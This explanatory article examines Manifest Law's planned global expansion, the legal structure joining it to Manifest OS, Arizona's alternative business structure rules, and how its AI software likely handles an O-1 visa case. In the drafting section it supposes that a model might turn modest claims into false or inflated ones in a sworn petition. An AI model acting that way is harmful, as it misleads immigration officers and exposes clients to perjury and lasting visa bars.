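# Manifest Law in London: how a US AI-native immigration firm plans to expand worldwide

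## The November 2026 announcement and the company behind it

Manifest Law is a US law firm that handles business immigration, which means getting and keeping permission for employees, founders and other skilled people to work in a country. Its lawyers use software from Manifest OS, a separate New York technology company that also runs their back office. On 3 November 2026, Manifest Law (2026) announced in a Business Wire release that Sophy King would become its president of international immigration and lead its worldwide expansion. King is the business's first UK hire. Her brief includes opening a London office and, within a year, having 40 offices and a presence in more than 100 jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own immigration law).

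### What a business immigration firm does

A foreign national usually needs a visa or permit to take a job, and many of these require an employer to act as sponsor, which means supporting the worker's visa and taking on legal duties for it. A business immigration lawyer works out which visa category the person fits, gathers the evidence, and prepares and files the forms. For many US categories, the main document is a petition, which asks the government to approve the person for that category and includes evidence and legal argument.

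The employer often pays, since it wants the worker. A lawyer in this field therefore spends a lot of time with human resources departments, and Manifest Law's advert for a *Corporate Practice Immigration Attorney* describes looking after those relationships as a large part of the job. The firm's page for employers, *Business Immigration Services Powered by Cutting-Edge AI*, lists services ranging from a company's first sponsored visa to programmes that move staff between several countries. The firm does not take asylum or deportation defence cases.

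Some clients come to the firm as individuals. Manifest Law's guide to US visas describes the H-1B as the common work visa, which requires an employer's sponsorship and selection in a lottery. It recommends the O-1 to people with exceptional talent and strong evidence of it. The EB-1A is a green card, or permanent residence, for people with sustained national or international acclaim, who can petition for it without an employer. The British market has a similar mix of clients. Chambers' *Corporate Immigration 2026* (2026), a legal guide to immigration rules around the world, describes one large UK team that acts for banks, technology businesses, drug makers and architects, as well as entrepreneurs who want to start a company in the UK.

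Work that crosses several borders is harder to buy. An employer with staff in a dozen countries needs advice on a dozen sets of rules and may end up with a different firm for each. Dan Mishin, the founder of Manifest OS, argues that these clients get uneven quality across countries and no single report on where their cases stand. That complaint is the commercial case for the expansion. King adds that a good adviser should be able to warn a client that it will need 20 work permits next year, rather than wait for the client to ask for them one at a time.

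Manifest Law calls itself "AI-native", a term for law firms that organised their work around AI software from the start, with lawyers reviewing and signing off what the software produces. An ordinary firm might instead buy an AI tool for its lawyers, who go on working and billing much as before. Mishin chose not to sell the software to existing firms, reasoning that firms that pay their lawyers for billing more hours have little reason to save time. In a July 2026 release, Haesung Kim, the firm's head of legal operations, described having "reorganized the work of an immigration firm" around the platform (Manifest Law, 2026). The software helps with collecting documents, filling in forms and drafting, while the lawyers handle strategy and advice. Manifest Law's *AI-powered. Boutique quality. Enterprise scale* promises prospective recruits technology that "removes the busywork rather than replacing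 the lawyer".

So "AI-native" describes a way of dividing up the work. A client cannot tell from the term how much of a case the software handles, or how well. Manifest advertises the "world's first" AI-native law firm model, but it is not the only company using the term. Global Legal Post's *AI legaltech start-up Manifest OS secures $60m funding at $750m valuation* described it as one of many start-ups in America and Europe now founding firms of this kind.

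### From Mishin's own visa to the first firm

Mishin is a Ukrainian entrepreneur based in New York who went through the US immigration system as a client, from an O-1 visa to citizenship. He told Bloomberg that the legal paperwork had cost him tens of thousands of dollars (*AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value*, 2026). Manifest OS says he also faced unclear timelines, poor communication and avoidable errors while paying premium fees. Mishin and the company told this story while raising money, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked it, but it does explain why a man with no background in law chose immigration law. He had previously set up June Homes, a technology-based property company, and co-founded NextStory Capital, a real estate investment business. According to Global Legal Post, he left both in 2025.

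Sources disagree about when the law firm was founded. Rose (2026) wrote in *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion*, for the trade news site Legal Futures, that the company had set it up "earlier this year". Manifest OS described its first firm as 18 months old in its April 2026 funding release, which would put the start in about October 2024. The firm was established in 2023 according to two entries titled *Manifest Law*, one in Martindale's directory of lawyers and one in CodeX TechIndex, Stanford University's index of legal technology companies.

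Arizona licenses alternative business structures (ABSs), law firms that non-lawyers may own in whole or part, and Manifest's first firm is one of them. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structures Directory* (2024), updated on 10 May 2024, does not list the firm. Six months later, according to the court's *Meeting Minutes November 12, 2024* (2024), its ABS committee considered an application from Manifest Legal Services, LLC and voted seven to none, with one member recused, to accept a staff recommendation to license the company. The court itself issues the licence, so it cannot have been in force before that day. But Manifest Legal Services was plainly in business, with an application ready for a vote, more than a year before 2026.

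The company's own dating therefore holds up to within a few weeks, unlike the 2026 date. Legal IT Insider's *Manifest OS raises $60m Series A to build AI-native law firm* noted that the company had been in stealth until the April 2026 funding, so a reader who first heard of it then could easily take the firm for a new one.

The 2023 date probably refers to something else called "Manifest Law", a brand shared by several lawyers and legal entities, including the Arizona company. Martindale's entry describes a five-person Manhattan practice that handled employment law, family visas and work visas, which sounds more like a small conventional firm than the business that went before the Arizona committee. It seems likely that the name was in use in New York by 2023 and that the Arizona firm adopted it later, though no official record confirms the New York use.

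Manifest OS, the software company, was most likely founded in 2024. Global Legal Post put its founding two years before April 2026, and Simplify's *Manifest OS*, a company profile on a jobs site, gives 2024. *Manifest OS* in Stanford's CodeX TechIndex gives 2025, but that index deserves less weight because in August 2026 it listed Manifest Law as inactive, a few weeks after the firm had recruited the head of the profession's national association.

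### The run-up to November

Manifest OS announced $60 million in funding on 28 April 2026. By then, the first firm had, by its own count, taken on more than 3,000 client engagements and had more than 100 immigration lawyers. The lawyer count includes co-counsel, who work at separate practices and share responsibility for a case, so it is not a count of employees. Mishin was already talking about unifying immigration services globally, and Legal IT Insider reported that the company planned to spend the money on that.

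In early May, Mishin told Legal Futures (*AI-powered US firm targets UK after $60m fund-raise*) that the company was working on an application for an ABS licence in England and Wales and intended to open there before the end of the year. He said it chose England because US clients wanted help with immigration elsewhere and because England already had an established system for licensing firms with outside owners. He then described the model as a platform on which independent lawyers build their own practices under the Manifest name, with shared technology and a shared back office. He hoped it would support 100 to 200 law firms in five years.

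Around the middle of the year, Manifest Law advertised a much smaller reach than it now aims for. Its page *The AI-Native Immigration Law Firm For Your Global Workforce* offered services in 20 or more jurisdictions to employers that needed more than 50 visas a year or help abroad.

Then on 1 July it hired Jeff Joseph as president of immigration strategy. Joseph was already president of the American Immigration Lawyers Association, which has roughly 18,000 members, and he kept that post. He joined from Berry, Appleman & Leiden, a firm known for corporate immigration, where he was a partner. He has practiced for nearly 30 years and has sued the federal government over its visa rules, including the worldwide visa ban during COVID-19. He is responsible for US strategy, so the company had no one of similar standing for the rest of the world until it appointed King four months later.

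### Sophy King

King's background is in immigration operations, and Rose reports that she is not a qualified lawyer. Her Cambridge degree is in Chinese. *Sophy King*, a staff profile from her later employer Envoy Global, describes a career of about 20 years that began at Emigra, an immigration company where she rose to run consulting and compliance teams for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She then managed knowledge for another company, Pro-Link GLOBAL, before founding Peregrine Immigration Management in 2011. Peregrine sold immigration consulting and software, a combination similar to that of the firm she has now joined. CIBT/Newland Chase, a much larger corporate immigration business, bought Peregrine in 2015.

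Her next job, as senior vice president of global immigration at Newland Chase, is the most relevant to the new post. King had to align the company's practices across 26 countries, manage the outside firms in its network and oversee its software. She then ran her own consultancy, Owl Immigration, until January 2022, when Envoy Global, a US company that combines immigration lawyers with technology, made her interim president of global immigration (Envoy Global, 2022). She later held the full title of president.

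King's background suits the role on paper. She has built and sold an immigration software business and run a multi-country operation. Her Newland Chase job is still an imperfect precedent, because it involved 26 countries, about a quarter of the number Manifest wants. Her task there was also to unify existing practices, whereas Manifest has yet to find many of its teams.

She told Rose that she wanted teams, not individuals, in every country on the list, and that "if you're using AI properly, you keep your team small on purpose". An office might therefore hold only a handful of people, which makes the target of 40 offices somewhat less surprising. Even so, 40 openings in a year is about one every nine days. Manifest OS had 55 employees in June 2026, according to Built In's *Manifest OS*, a profile on a recruitment site, though that number excludes the lawyers who practise under the brand.

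### What had happened by the end of November

Only the hire has clearly happened. The London office had not yet opened when King spoke to Rose in early November. King thought that the UK operation would "likely" come under the Immigration Advice Authority, which registers immigration advisers who are not regulated as lawyers, and that it did not need an ABS licence for the moment. In May, Mishin had been preparing to apply for one. King also intends to employ lawyers and other immigration professionals in the UK directly, whereas the original American model relied on independent lawyers joining a platform.

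On 30 November, Manifest Law's website still listed offices only in Phoenix and New York City and did not include King among the leaders it introduced. It described the firm's mission as bringing talented people to America. Companies are often slow to update their websites, so this is weak evidence that no work was under way in London, but better evidence that the firm was not yet inviting clients to an office there.

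Manifest seems to have announced its expansion to 100 countries twice, first as completed and then as a goal. According to a summary dated 27 October, which Simplify credits to the Associated Press, Manifest has expanded its immigration practice to more than 100 countries. A week later, Rose reported the same number as a goal for the coming year. Both accounts include the same remark from Mishin about listening to clients, so they are probably based on the same company material.

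Both versions could be true if the October figure counts places where the firm will accept a case and pass it to local counsel (a lawyer or licensed adviser entitled to advise on that country's law), while King's brief is to put Manifest's own teams there. Mishin describes the business as local counsel joined to a central team and one operating system, which fits that reading, but it remains a guess. Rose's version is safer to rely on because he interviewed both King and Mishin, and in it the worldwide network is a plan.

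The growth figures are similarly imprecise. Mishin told Rose that revenue had risen tenfold during 2026 but would not give the amount, so the claim doesn't show how large the business is. In the October summary, it is the "corporate law business" that has grown tenfold, which may not be the same measure. It also lists more than 400 corporate clients in the US. In April, the company said it had supported over 150 corporate immigration programmes. If a client and a programme are roughly the same thing, the corporate side more than doubled in six months, which would be fast growth but far less than tenfold.

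Mishin also said that Manifest would enter a second area of law in 2027 but declined to name it. Baker and Ochsner (2026), reporting on the April funding for Bloomberg, had mentioned tax law as a possibility. The London office would open in the same year the company takes on an unfamiliar field in the US.

It is also not entirely clear which company King works for. Rose places her at Manifest OS, the technology company, while the release announcing her appointment came from Manifest Law and presented her as leading the law firm's expansion. This may be only a matter of titles for King, who will not be giving legal advice herself. But clients in London will need to know which company employs the advisers she hires there and which is responsible for their advice.

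## How the software company and the law firm are joined

Manifest OS and Manifest Law are separate companies, probably because nearly every US state bars people who are not lawyers from owning a law firm or taking a share of its fees. Arizona has dropped this rule, which is why the first Manifest firm is licensed there, but the firm takes clients from across the country.

### The rule against outside owners

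State supreme courts regulate American lawyers. Most base their conduct rules on models from the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, and many states have a version of its Model Rule 5.4, according to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*. The rule bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers, forming partnerships with them to practise law, or practising in firms that non-lawyers partly own.

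The rule, titled "Professional Independence of a Lawyer", addresses the worry that an owner's financial interests could influence legal advice. For example, if an engineer with a thin record of achievement asks about an EB-1A green card, a careful lawyer might advise waiting two years, while an owner who earns money whenever the firm files a petition would rather file now. A lawyer who owns the firm has the same incentive, but can lose the right to practise by acting on it, a risk that an investor does not face. Yosi Yahoudai, who co-founded a personal injury firm in California, told The Washington Times (2026) that with outside owners, law practices may become "more driven by profits than helping people".

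Rule 5.4 allows a law firm to buy services. A management services company sells a law firm technology, staff and administration for a fee, without owning the firm. Healthcare investors know the arrangement well, according to Dykema's *Illinois Takes Aim at Legal MSOs*, and some law firms now see it as a way to get capital and support while their lawyers remain the owners. Setting the fee is delicate, because a percentage of the firm's revenue starts to look like a share of its legal fees, whereas a flat monthly charge for software looks like any other bill.

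### Arizona's exception

Arizona abolished its version of the rule in 2020. The state Supreme Court's licensing rules for ABSs, *Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section 7-209* (2020), took effect on 1 January 2021. The court hoped that investment and new technology would make ordinary legal help, including immigration help, cheaper.

The State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the steps in an application. Court staff check the backgrounds of the main owners and managers. A committee then questions the applicant at a public meeting and makes a recommendation, and the supreme court decides. The company must renew its licence every two years. The licence does not allow the company itself to practise law, which only individual lawyers may do.

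Every ABS must also have a compliance lawyer, an Arizona lawyer who is paid by the firm and answers for its conduct. This lawyer is the main safeguard inside an ABS. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-227* (2025) made the job more demanding. The compliance lawyer must have decision-making authority in the firm and no disciplinary suspension in the past ten years, and may do the job for at most three firms. The duties include supervising the firm, auditing its policies twice a year and reporting substantial breaches to the State Bar.

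Under the same code, an outsider's stake in a law firm includes shares, as well as a right to be paid for software or management services if the amount depends on the firm's revenue or profits. Manifest OS could therefore have an economic interest in the Arizona firm without owning any of it. Since December 2025, Arizona has vetted people and companies with a direct stake of at least 25%, up from 10%, along with anyone who has decision-making authority.

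In its first full year, Arizona's programme drew 32 applications. The committee recommended 15, and the court approved all 15. The state had 72 licensed firms in May 2024 and 136 by April 2025, according to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). By April 2026 it had approved more than 150 applications. The number of firms in business may be lower, because some licensees leave. Three gave up their licences in the year covered by the Committee on Alternative Business Structures' *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025).

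Arizona is almost the only state that allows outside ownership of law firms. Utah approved a two-year trial shortly before Arizona acted, but Arizona was the first to make the change permanent, as Legal Futures reported in *Arizona to drop rule banning non-lawyer ownership of law firms*. Law on Call, a firm with no lawyers among its owners, had permission to operate in both states by November 2022. Northwest Registered Agent announced the second licence in *Arizona Supreme Court Approves ABS License for Law on Call* (2022). Utah has since narrowed its programme, with stricter vetting and more attention to people who struggle to get legal help.

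The District of Columbia, which is not a state, has had a limited exception since 1991 for non-lawyers who support a firm's legal work. Washington State's supreme court has approved a pilot, according to an updated version of the article in The Washington Times. *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms* (O’Brien, 2026) reported in October that Tennessee had considered and rejected the idea. So Arizona still appears to be the only state with a permanent programme open to law firms in general. The state borrowed the term "alternative business structure" from England and Wales.

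### The companies that share the Manifest name

The small print on Manifest Law's website lists three of the legal entities that share the brand. The structure below includes these entities, the technology companies and the outside lawyers.

| Part | Public role | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest OS | Builds the software and runs the back office | Does it own any of the Arizona firm? |
| Manifest Legal Services LLC | Holds the Arizona ABS licence | Who owns it? |
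| Manifest Legal Solutions LLC | Appears in the list of entities | What does it do? |
| Manifest Law PLLC | Appears in the list of entities | Who owns it, and in which states does it work? |
| Manifest Legal Tech, Inc. | Operates the law firm's website | How does it relate to Manifest OS? |
| Co-counsel | Run separate practices and share cases with the Arizona firm | How many are there? |

A PLLC is a professional limited liability company, a form that states generally reserve for licensed professionals. Manifest Law PLLC is therefore probably the conventional part of the group, owned by lawyers and able to work in states that still apply Rule 5.4. If so, Manifest OS would serve it as a management services company. The role of Manifest Legal Solutions is less clear. Another version of Manifest Law's small print omits it, so it may be a later addition.

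Manifest Law and Manifest OS are separate companies, but one could still own the other. In its April funding release, Manifest OS said that it had "incubated" the first firm under Arizona's programme, but did not say whether it had a stake in it. The answer may be in the firm's licence application, because Arizona makes application materials public with some redactions.

Manifest OS, the software company, recruits and trains paralegals, administrators and legal writers, who work under lawyers' supervision. It also handles business development, client intake, quality checks, billing and collections. According to the company, only lawyers have authority over strategy, case decisions and advice. The software company therefore does much of the work that a client would associate with the law firm, including the first conversation and the bill. The release does not make clear which company employs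 the support staff after training.

Little is public about how money moves between the companies. The best evidence is a statement in the same release that firms on the platform put their profits into research and development instead of partners' bonuses. Since Manifest OS builds the technology, some of the law firm's earnings presumably reach it as a service fee, a share of profits or both. An ABS may make either kind of payment. A lawyer-owned firm in a state with Rule 5.4 may pay for services but not hand over a share of its legal fees. The terms of the contract between Manifest OS and Manifest Law PLLC would therefore be important, but neither company has published them.

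### One client in Texas

An engineer in Austin, Texas, who wants to petition for her own EB-1A green card would start on the law firm's website. Under Manifest Law's *Terms of Use*, using the platform does not make her anyone's client, and she needs a separate agreement with a licensed attorney. Staff recruited by Manifest OS would probably handle her first enquiry.

She then signs a retainer agreement, the contract between a lawyer and a client. Manifest Law says it specifies which lawyer she is hiring and who is legally responsible for the work. Her lawyer might work for the Arizona ABS or be one of its outside co-counsel. Once the petition is ready, the lawyer sends it to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the federal agency that decides these cases.

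The lawyer does not need a Texas licence. Immigration law is federal, and federal regulations allow a lawyer in good standing with any state's bar to represent clients before the agencies that apply it. Manifest relies on this in Arizona too, where Manifest Law's *Pro Bono Program · Arizona* offers local families free consultations and introduces a lawyer licensed in Massachusetts. The permission covers only federal immigration work. If the engineer also wants advice on her employment contract under Texas law, she will need someone entitled to practise there.

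In her case, a Texas lawyer might even be the harder choice. According to The Washington Times, the Texas Center for Legal Ethics concluded in 2025 that lawyers cannot work as attorneys in a firm that non-lawyers own. A lawyer from Arizona or Massachusetts who works for the ABS has less to fear from the Texas bar than a Texas lawyer in the same job.

If the lawyer then missed a deadline, the engineer would first bring a claim against whoever signed the retainer agreement with her. This is because Manifest states in its small print that the shared name does not make the lawyers and entities partners or responsible for each other's mistakes. If the mistake came from the software, or from a paralegal Manifest OS had recruited, she might also try to sue Manifest OS, and it's hard to predict how a court would treat the disclaimer.

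She would also want to know whether the responsible party had insurance. An Arizona ABS must tell the State Bar each year whether it has professional liability insurance, and the bar makes the answer public, but that provision does not require the firm to buy any. An outside co-counsel would be subject to the rules of the state that licensed them.

### From platform to employer

When Manifest OS announced its funding in April, it presented itself mainly as a partner for independent lawyers. Legal Tech News' *Manifest OS Announces $60M Series A to Build AI Software* (2026) therefore described it as a provider of software and back-office services to affiliated firms. But the company's release also mentioned lawyers who joined "as attorneys or co-counsel", so some may already have been employees.

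In that release, Manifest OS said that more than 5,000 lawyers had applied and that it had accepted fewer than 1%, which comes to about 50 people. But it also counted more than 100 lawyers in total. Unless far more than 5,000 applied, around half of the lawyers must have joined another way. Some were perhaps co-counsel whom the company had approached itself.

By the summer the firm looked more like an ordinary employer. Jeff Joseph joined the firm itself in July, and Manifest Law said in the announcement that it was "actively hiring" immigration attorneys. It has a managing attorney, Avi Goldenberg, and a head of legal quality, Sairah Saeed, a former associate general counsel at USCIS. King's plan to hire in London also fits this model, though in May Mishin was still describing a platform for independent lawyers.

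A firm that employs its lawyers can train them in one way of working and check what they produce, and clients can more easily tell who is responsible. But the firm also has to pay them when work is slow. Lawyers' independence is a harder problem, because a co-counsel who dislikes how Manifest wants a case handled can leave and keep a practice, while an employee who objects risks a salary. This makes the concern behind Rule 5.4 more pressing in a firm that employs its lawyers, if the people in charge answer to outside owners.

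### The evidence from Arizona

Critics think this pressure is already visible in Arizona. Lauren Zelt, who runs a group that campaigns against lawsuit abuse, told The Washington Times that once outside money enters, the work becomes "about maximizing volume, generating leads, and driving up settlement value".

In February 2026 Laura Gersony of the Arizona Republic reported, in an investigation summarised by LawNext, that more than a dozen of the programme's licensees had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection law. The allegations ranged from illegal robocalls to a scheme aimed at car accident victims in Alabama. Some licensees operated more like call centres, advertising for clients and passing them to lawyers elsewhere. At least half did business in other states, and only about a tenth emphasised Arizona in their marketing. Only two firms had been disciplined, both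 mildly. Ann Timmer, the state's chief justice, defended the programme and said the court lacked the capacity to monitor people all the time.

Stanford researchers had reached a very different conclusion in June 2025, finding "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm" in Arizona and Utah. Utah's regulators had received 20 complaints, and the researchers put the rate of harm there at about one case for every 5,869 legal services. Two Arizona firms had faced formal discipline by then for failures in procedure and oversight, but the researchers saw no systematic harm to clients.

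Both accounts could be accurate. The Stanford team relied on official records, so its Arizona figure is low partly because regulators rarely took action, and Timmer's remark suggests they would miss a lot. Gersony talked to clients and read court files, which is a better way to find harm, but many of her cases are accusations not yet proven. Neither compared ABSs with ordinary law firms, some of which also mistreat clients. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that she had yet to see data on whether ABSs harm consumers at a higher rate. The Arizona record is a reason to supervise ABSs more closely, but without that comparison it can't show that outside ownership caused the harm.

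A reply to the programme's critics in *Letters to AJC Members*, addressed to the council that advises on Arizona's court rules, also argues that a national firm with an Arizona licence comes under the state's supervision. This seems right. Arizona can ask about any stake Manifest OS has in the ABS. But if Manifest OS only sells services to a lawyer-owned firm in another state, that state's bar supervises the lawyers and may have little power over Manifest OS.

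The complaints in Arizona may not apply well to immigration. Gersony found the most troubling conduct in personal injury and mass tort work (claims by many people against the same defendant), where the Stanford researchers had already flagged a concentration of ABSs. Firms in those fields often take a share of a settlement, so they can justify spending a lot on advertising to find a promising client. Manifest charges fixed fees, and LawNext does not mention it among the accused firms. Its corporate clients also have staff who can compare immigration firms. An individual paying for a first green card petition is more exposed, because they will find it hard to judge whether the petition was worth filing.

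Arizona has since tightened its rules. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-31* (2026) requires licensed firms to at least partly serve people in Arizona, and their lawyers to provide some legal services themselves. In *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026), Bloomberg Law interpreted this to mean that firms can no longer rely on referrals alone.

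The court seems serious about the local connection. In June 2026 a divided committee recommended a licence for DMX Partners, but the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-98* (2026) found that the company lacked a sufficient link to the state. Manifest's Phoenix office and free consultations for Arizona families should help it meet the same test. It may need to do so soon, because if the court issued Manifest's licence shortly after the committee's vote in November 2024, the first two-year renewal would fall around the end of 2026.

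### The ethics counsel on the licensing committee

Gersony also reported that several members of the ABS committee earn money by advising firms that apply to it. An ethics expert told her they should step down.

Taylor Bell, a lawyer in Scottsdale, Arizona, is Manifest OS's outside counsel on legal ethics and ABS matters and also a member of the committee. Manifest Law discloses both roles on its website. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-182* (2025) appointed Bell after the committee's 2024 vote on Manifest Legal Services, for a term that runs to the end of 2028. LawNext's account of the investigation does not name Bell.

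Committee members can recuse themselves from a decision because of a possible conflict of interest, and one member did so in the 2024 vote. The court makes the final decision on every new licence, but the code allows the committee itself to renew a licence. Bell's recusal would therefore matter more for Manifest's renewal than for a new application.

### Limits in other states

Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited its lawyers from sharing fees with firms owned by non-lawyers. Florida, Maryland and Texas also limit lawyers' work with out-of-state ABSs. These limits are a problem for Manifest's co-counsel arrangements, in which the outside lawyer and the Arizona firm presumably share the fee. Manifest could instead give a Californian's case to a lawyer licensed elsewhere, or to Manifest Law PLLC if that company has no outside owners. Either would be simpler with lawyers on its own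 payroll, which may be part of the reason for hiring them.

Illinois has gone further by also regulating management services companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 7 August 2026, making Illinois the second state to legislate against investors' influence on law firms, according to Holland & Knight's *Illinois Governor Signs Bill Limiting Investor Influence on Law Firms* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0801*, a company that non-lawyers own or control may not interfere with a lawyer's professional judgement, hire or dismiss a law firm's lawyers or paralegals, set productivity targets for them, or charge the firm a fee based on its revenue or profits. A law firm must tell clients about any management agreement and its main terms. Each violation can cost $10,000 or three times the client's losses, whichever is more. Illinois lawyers may share fees with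 an out-of-state ABS only under narrow conditions, including that they are also licensed in the ABS's home state.

The act probably does not cover Manifest. It has two conditions, that a law firm's annual revenue is below $300 million and that the firm earns most of its revenue from contingency fees, which a client pays only if the case succeeds. A firm probably has to meet both, and a fixed-fee immigration practice does not meet the second. The wording is loose enough to argue that either is sufficient, in which case Manifest would probably be covered. The act also does not affect existing contracts.

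Even so, the prohibited activities look a lot like the back-office work that Manifest OS described in April, which included recruiting paralegals and running quality assurance. If another state passed the same law without the contingency-fee condition, the law firm would have to hire its own paralegals there, and Manifest OS would have to charge a price that did not rise with the firm's revenue.

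## How a work visa case goes through the software, in the US and in the UK

Manifest OS has not published a technical description of its software. The public evidence comes from the law firm's sales pages, the April funding release and job adverts, which are inconsistent in places about who does what. Following one case helps show how the parts probably fit together.

For example, a start-up in New York might want to hire a Brazilian engineer. She has written four papers on making AI models smaller, reviews submissions for a conference, and wrote a program that several large companies use. She was not selected in the H-1B lottery, so the start-up is considering an O-1A, the type of O-1 visa for people in science, education, business or athletics.

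### What an O-1 petition has to prove

To qualify under federal regulations, she needs either a major international award, such as a Nobel Prize, or evidence for at least three of eight criteria: recognised prizes, membership of selective associations, published material about her, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. Meeting three is not enough by itself, because the officer then looks at all the evidence together and decides whether she is among the small percentage of people at the very top of her field.

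Words like "major" and "distinguished" leave a lot of room for argument. In one example from Manifest Law's *Immigration that Just Works, so Your Team Can Focus on What Matters*, another firm had told a technology company's senior HR leader that she had no viable route. Manifest's lawyers argued that designing a company's culture was a creative discipline, and she got an O-1B, the version for the arts. Another client got a visa for transferred managers although nobody reported to her, because she controlled a function across several businesses. The firm chose these cases to advertise itself, so they don't show how often such arguments succeed, but they illustrate the kind of reasoning its drafting software has to support.

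The engineer cannot petition for herself, so an employer or a US agent has to file the petition. A company she partly owns may also be able to file it.

### The eligibility check

The engineer starts with a free online quiz about her career. If the result is favourable, she books a consultation with a lawyer. Manifest Law's *O-1 Visa Lawyers* lists one to three days for the quiz and consultation together. The firm also offers employers same-day evaluations of job candidates.

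Manifest has not explained how it scores the quiz, but *Fullstack Developer*, an advert on the jobs site Teal, lists "case evaluation" among the AI features to build. A language model probably compares the engineer's answers or CV with the criteria and gives a provisional view. The lawyer then makes the real decision. In an advert for consultation attorneys, Manifest Law asks them to assess the strength of a case, recommend a visa category and turn away people who don't fit.

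If the check is too generous, the engineer pays for a weak petition, though the lawyer has a chance to stop her. If it is too strict, she may never reach a lawyer, since the consultation depends on the quiz. The second mistake could easily happen to her. Manifest Law's *O-1A Visa Immigration Legal Services* condenses the eight criteria into three groups and leaves out original contributions of major significance, the criterion that fits her widely used program. That is only a sales page, though, and the quiz may well ask about such work.

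After the consultation, the engineer may get a different lawyer. Legal Futures reported in May that clients can choose their lawyer, and that otherwise firms under the Manifest brand can pick up cases from an internal marketplace. The consultation attorney hands the case to a production team that was not on the call, so anything the engineer explained there needs to be passed on.

### The questionnaire and the documents

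The engineer now gets a personal checklist and access to a secure portal, where she answers questions and uploads documents. Manifest allows three to six weeks for this. The start-up must supply the contract and information about itself. Large sponsors may add their own checks. Stony Brook University's *Initiating an O-1 Request* allows five to seven business days for an internal review before the university sends a case to its lawyers.

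According to Manifest OS, Manifest's lawyers use AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task with limited supervision) from "document gathering and questionnaires" onwards. The company doesn't give details, but such a system would typically suggest follow-up questions, sort the uploaded documents, copy names and dates from them, and send reminders about anything missing.

People are still heavily involved. According to Manifest Law's advert for paralegals, they lead clients through collecting evidence, prepare government forms and compile exhibits, all of which sounds like work for the agents. The paralegals probably run the agents and correct the results, but the agents may instead do less than the funding release suggests.

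Some routine errors at this stage can cause serious problems. For example, Brazilians often have two surnames, and if the software splits them differently on two documents, someone has to explain the mismatch later. A document in Portuguese needs a full English translation and a translator's certificate, so raw machine translation is not enough.

The firm also offers some clients an "evidence coach". Manifest has not defined the role closely, but it warns that coaching doesn't guarantee approval. There is little risk if the coach only helps the engineer find old emails and conference programmes, but encouraging her to collect new awards or press coverage for the petition could harm her case, because an officer may doubt evidence that appeared just before the filing.

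### Matching the evidence to the criteria

Lawyers did this step long before AI. At Holland & Hart, a conventional US firm, they read everything the client has sent and index it by criterion, as the firm's *O-1 Process Flow Chart* shows. They draft the letters and the legal brief only after that.

Manifest's software probably produces a similar index. The company advertised engineering jobs on Built In that involve "retrieval" and "orchestration" systems for AI agents. Retrieval means finding the relevant passages in a large set of documents and passing them to the model, and orchestration means giving several agents their tasks in the right order. Both would help sort hundreds of pages under eight headings, but the company has not confirmed that it uses them for this.

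The engineer's case is easy to make under two headings, since her papers count as scholarly articles and her conference reviews count as judging. Her program is harder, because the petition has to prove that the program is significant as well as that it exists. Letters from the companies that use it would help, as would figures on how many people use it. To show that her pay is high, the petition would have to compare it with the pay of other engineers in the same area.

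A model could count a news story about her employer as published material about her, which the regulation doesn't allow. It could also accept every criterion that has some evidence. A lawyer may prefer to argue three criteria well, since a weak claim to a fourth can make the officer more sceptical of the rest. Manifest leaves that strategic choice to lawyers.

### Drafting the letters and filling in the forms

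The index, the exhibits and notes from the engineer's interviews now go into the draft. The main document is a petition letter, sometimes called a cover memo, which explains how the evidence meets each criterion. Letters from experts who know her work support the petition letter, and a personal statement may too.

Manifest's accounts of who writes these documents differ. The funding release says AI agents help with "form filling and drafting", while the O-1 page says the client's attorney "drafts the full petition". Manifest Law's *Junior Immigration Attorney* advert assigns petition letters to junior lawyers, and the paralegal advert assigns expert letters and cover letters to paralegals. All four could be true if a model writes the first version, a paralegal or junior lawyer revises it, and the responsible attorney approves it. In that case, "drafts" can mean anything from writing a letter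 to correcting one, and the client can't tell which her attorney will do.

The company employs lawyers to teach the software how to draft. According to Manifest OS's job advert *Legal Architect*, they write prompts for large language models, design workflows that follow an experienced lawyer's approach, and divide areas of law into steps that software can perform. The advert's example is securities offerings, so the immigration workflow may differ. But the advert suggests that the software drafts a petition in parts, perhaps one criterion at a time, which are easier to check against the exhibits than a whole letter generated at once.

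Y Combinator (2026), a start-up investor, gives a more specific account of a rival, the three-person company LegalOS. LegalOS's agents draft the petition's narrative, compile evidence and anticipate the government's objections. The company designed its process after studying 12,000 successful petitions. That should be a good way to learn what an approved petition looks like, but without refused petitions for comparison it is hard to know which features led to approval.

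When drafting, a model might make a false or inflated statement, such as changing "several companies use her program" to "her program is an industry standard". The employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury, and a deliberate misrepresentation can bar the engineer from the US long after the case is over. If one system drafts five expert letters in the same style, the officer may wonder whether the experts hold those opinions, so each expert should correct their draft before signing it.

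The forms are better suited to automation. The main one, Form I-129, requires facts that are already in the passport, contract and company records, and software can check whether the answers agree. Haesung Kim of Manifest Law said that filling in forms by hand usually takes up immigration lawyers' days, but that the firm's lawyers now largely avoid it. Mistakes on the forms are usually simple, such as a job title that differs from the one in the contract or the use of an outdated edition.

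### Where the lawyers check the work

Every AI-generated document goes through "multiple rounds of attorney review and final sign-off", according to the funding release. The firm promises on its small-business page that a second lawyer reviews every case. On the two most expensive of its four O-1 plans, a former USCIS officer also reads the petition before filing.

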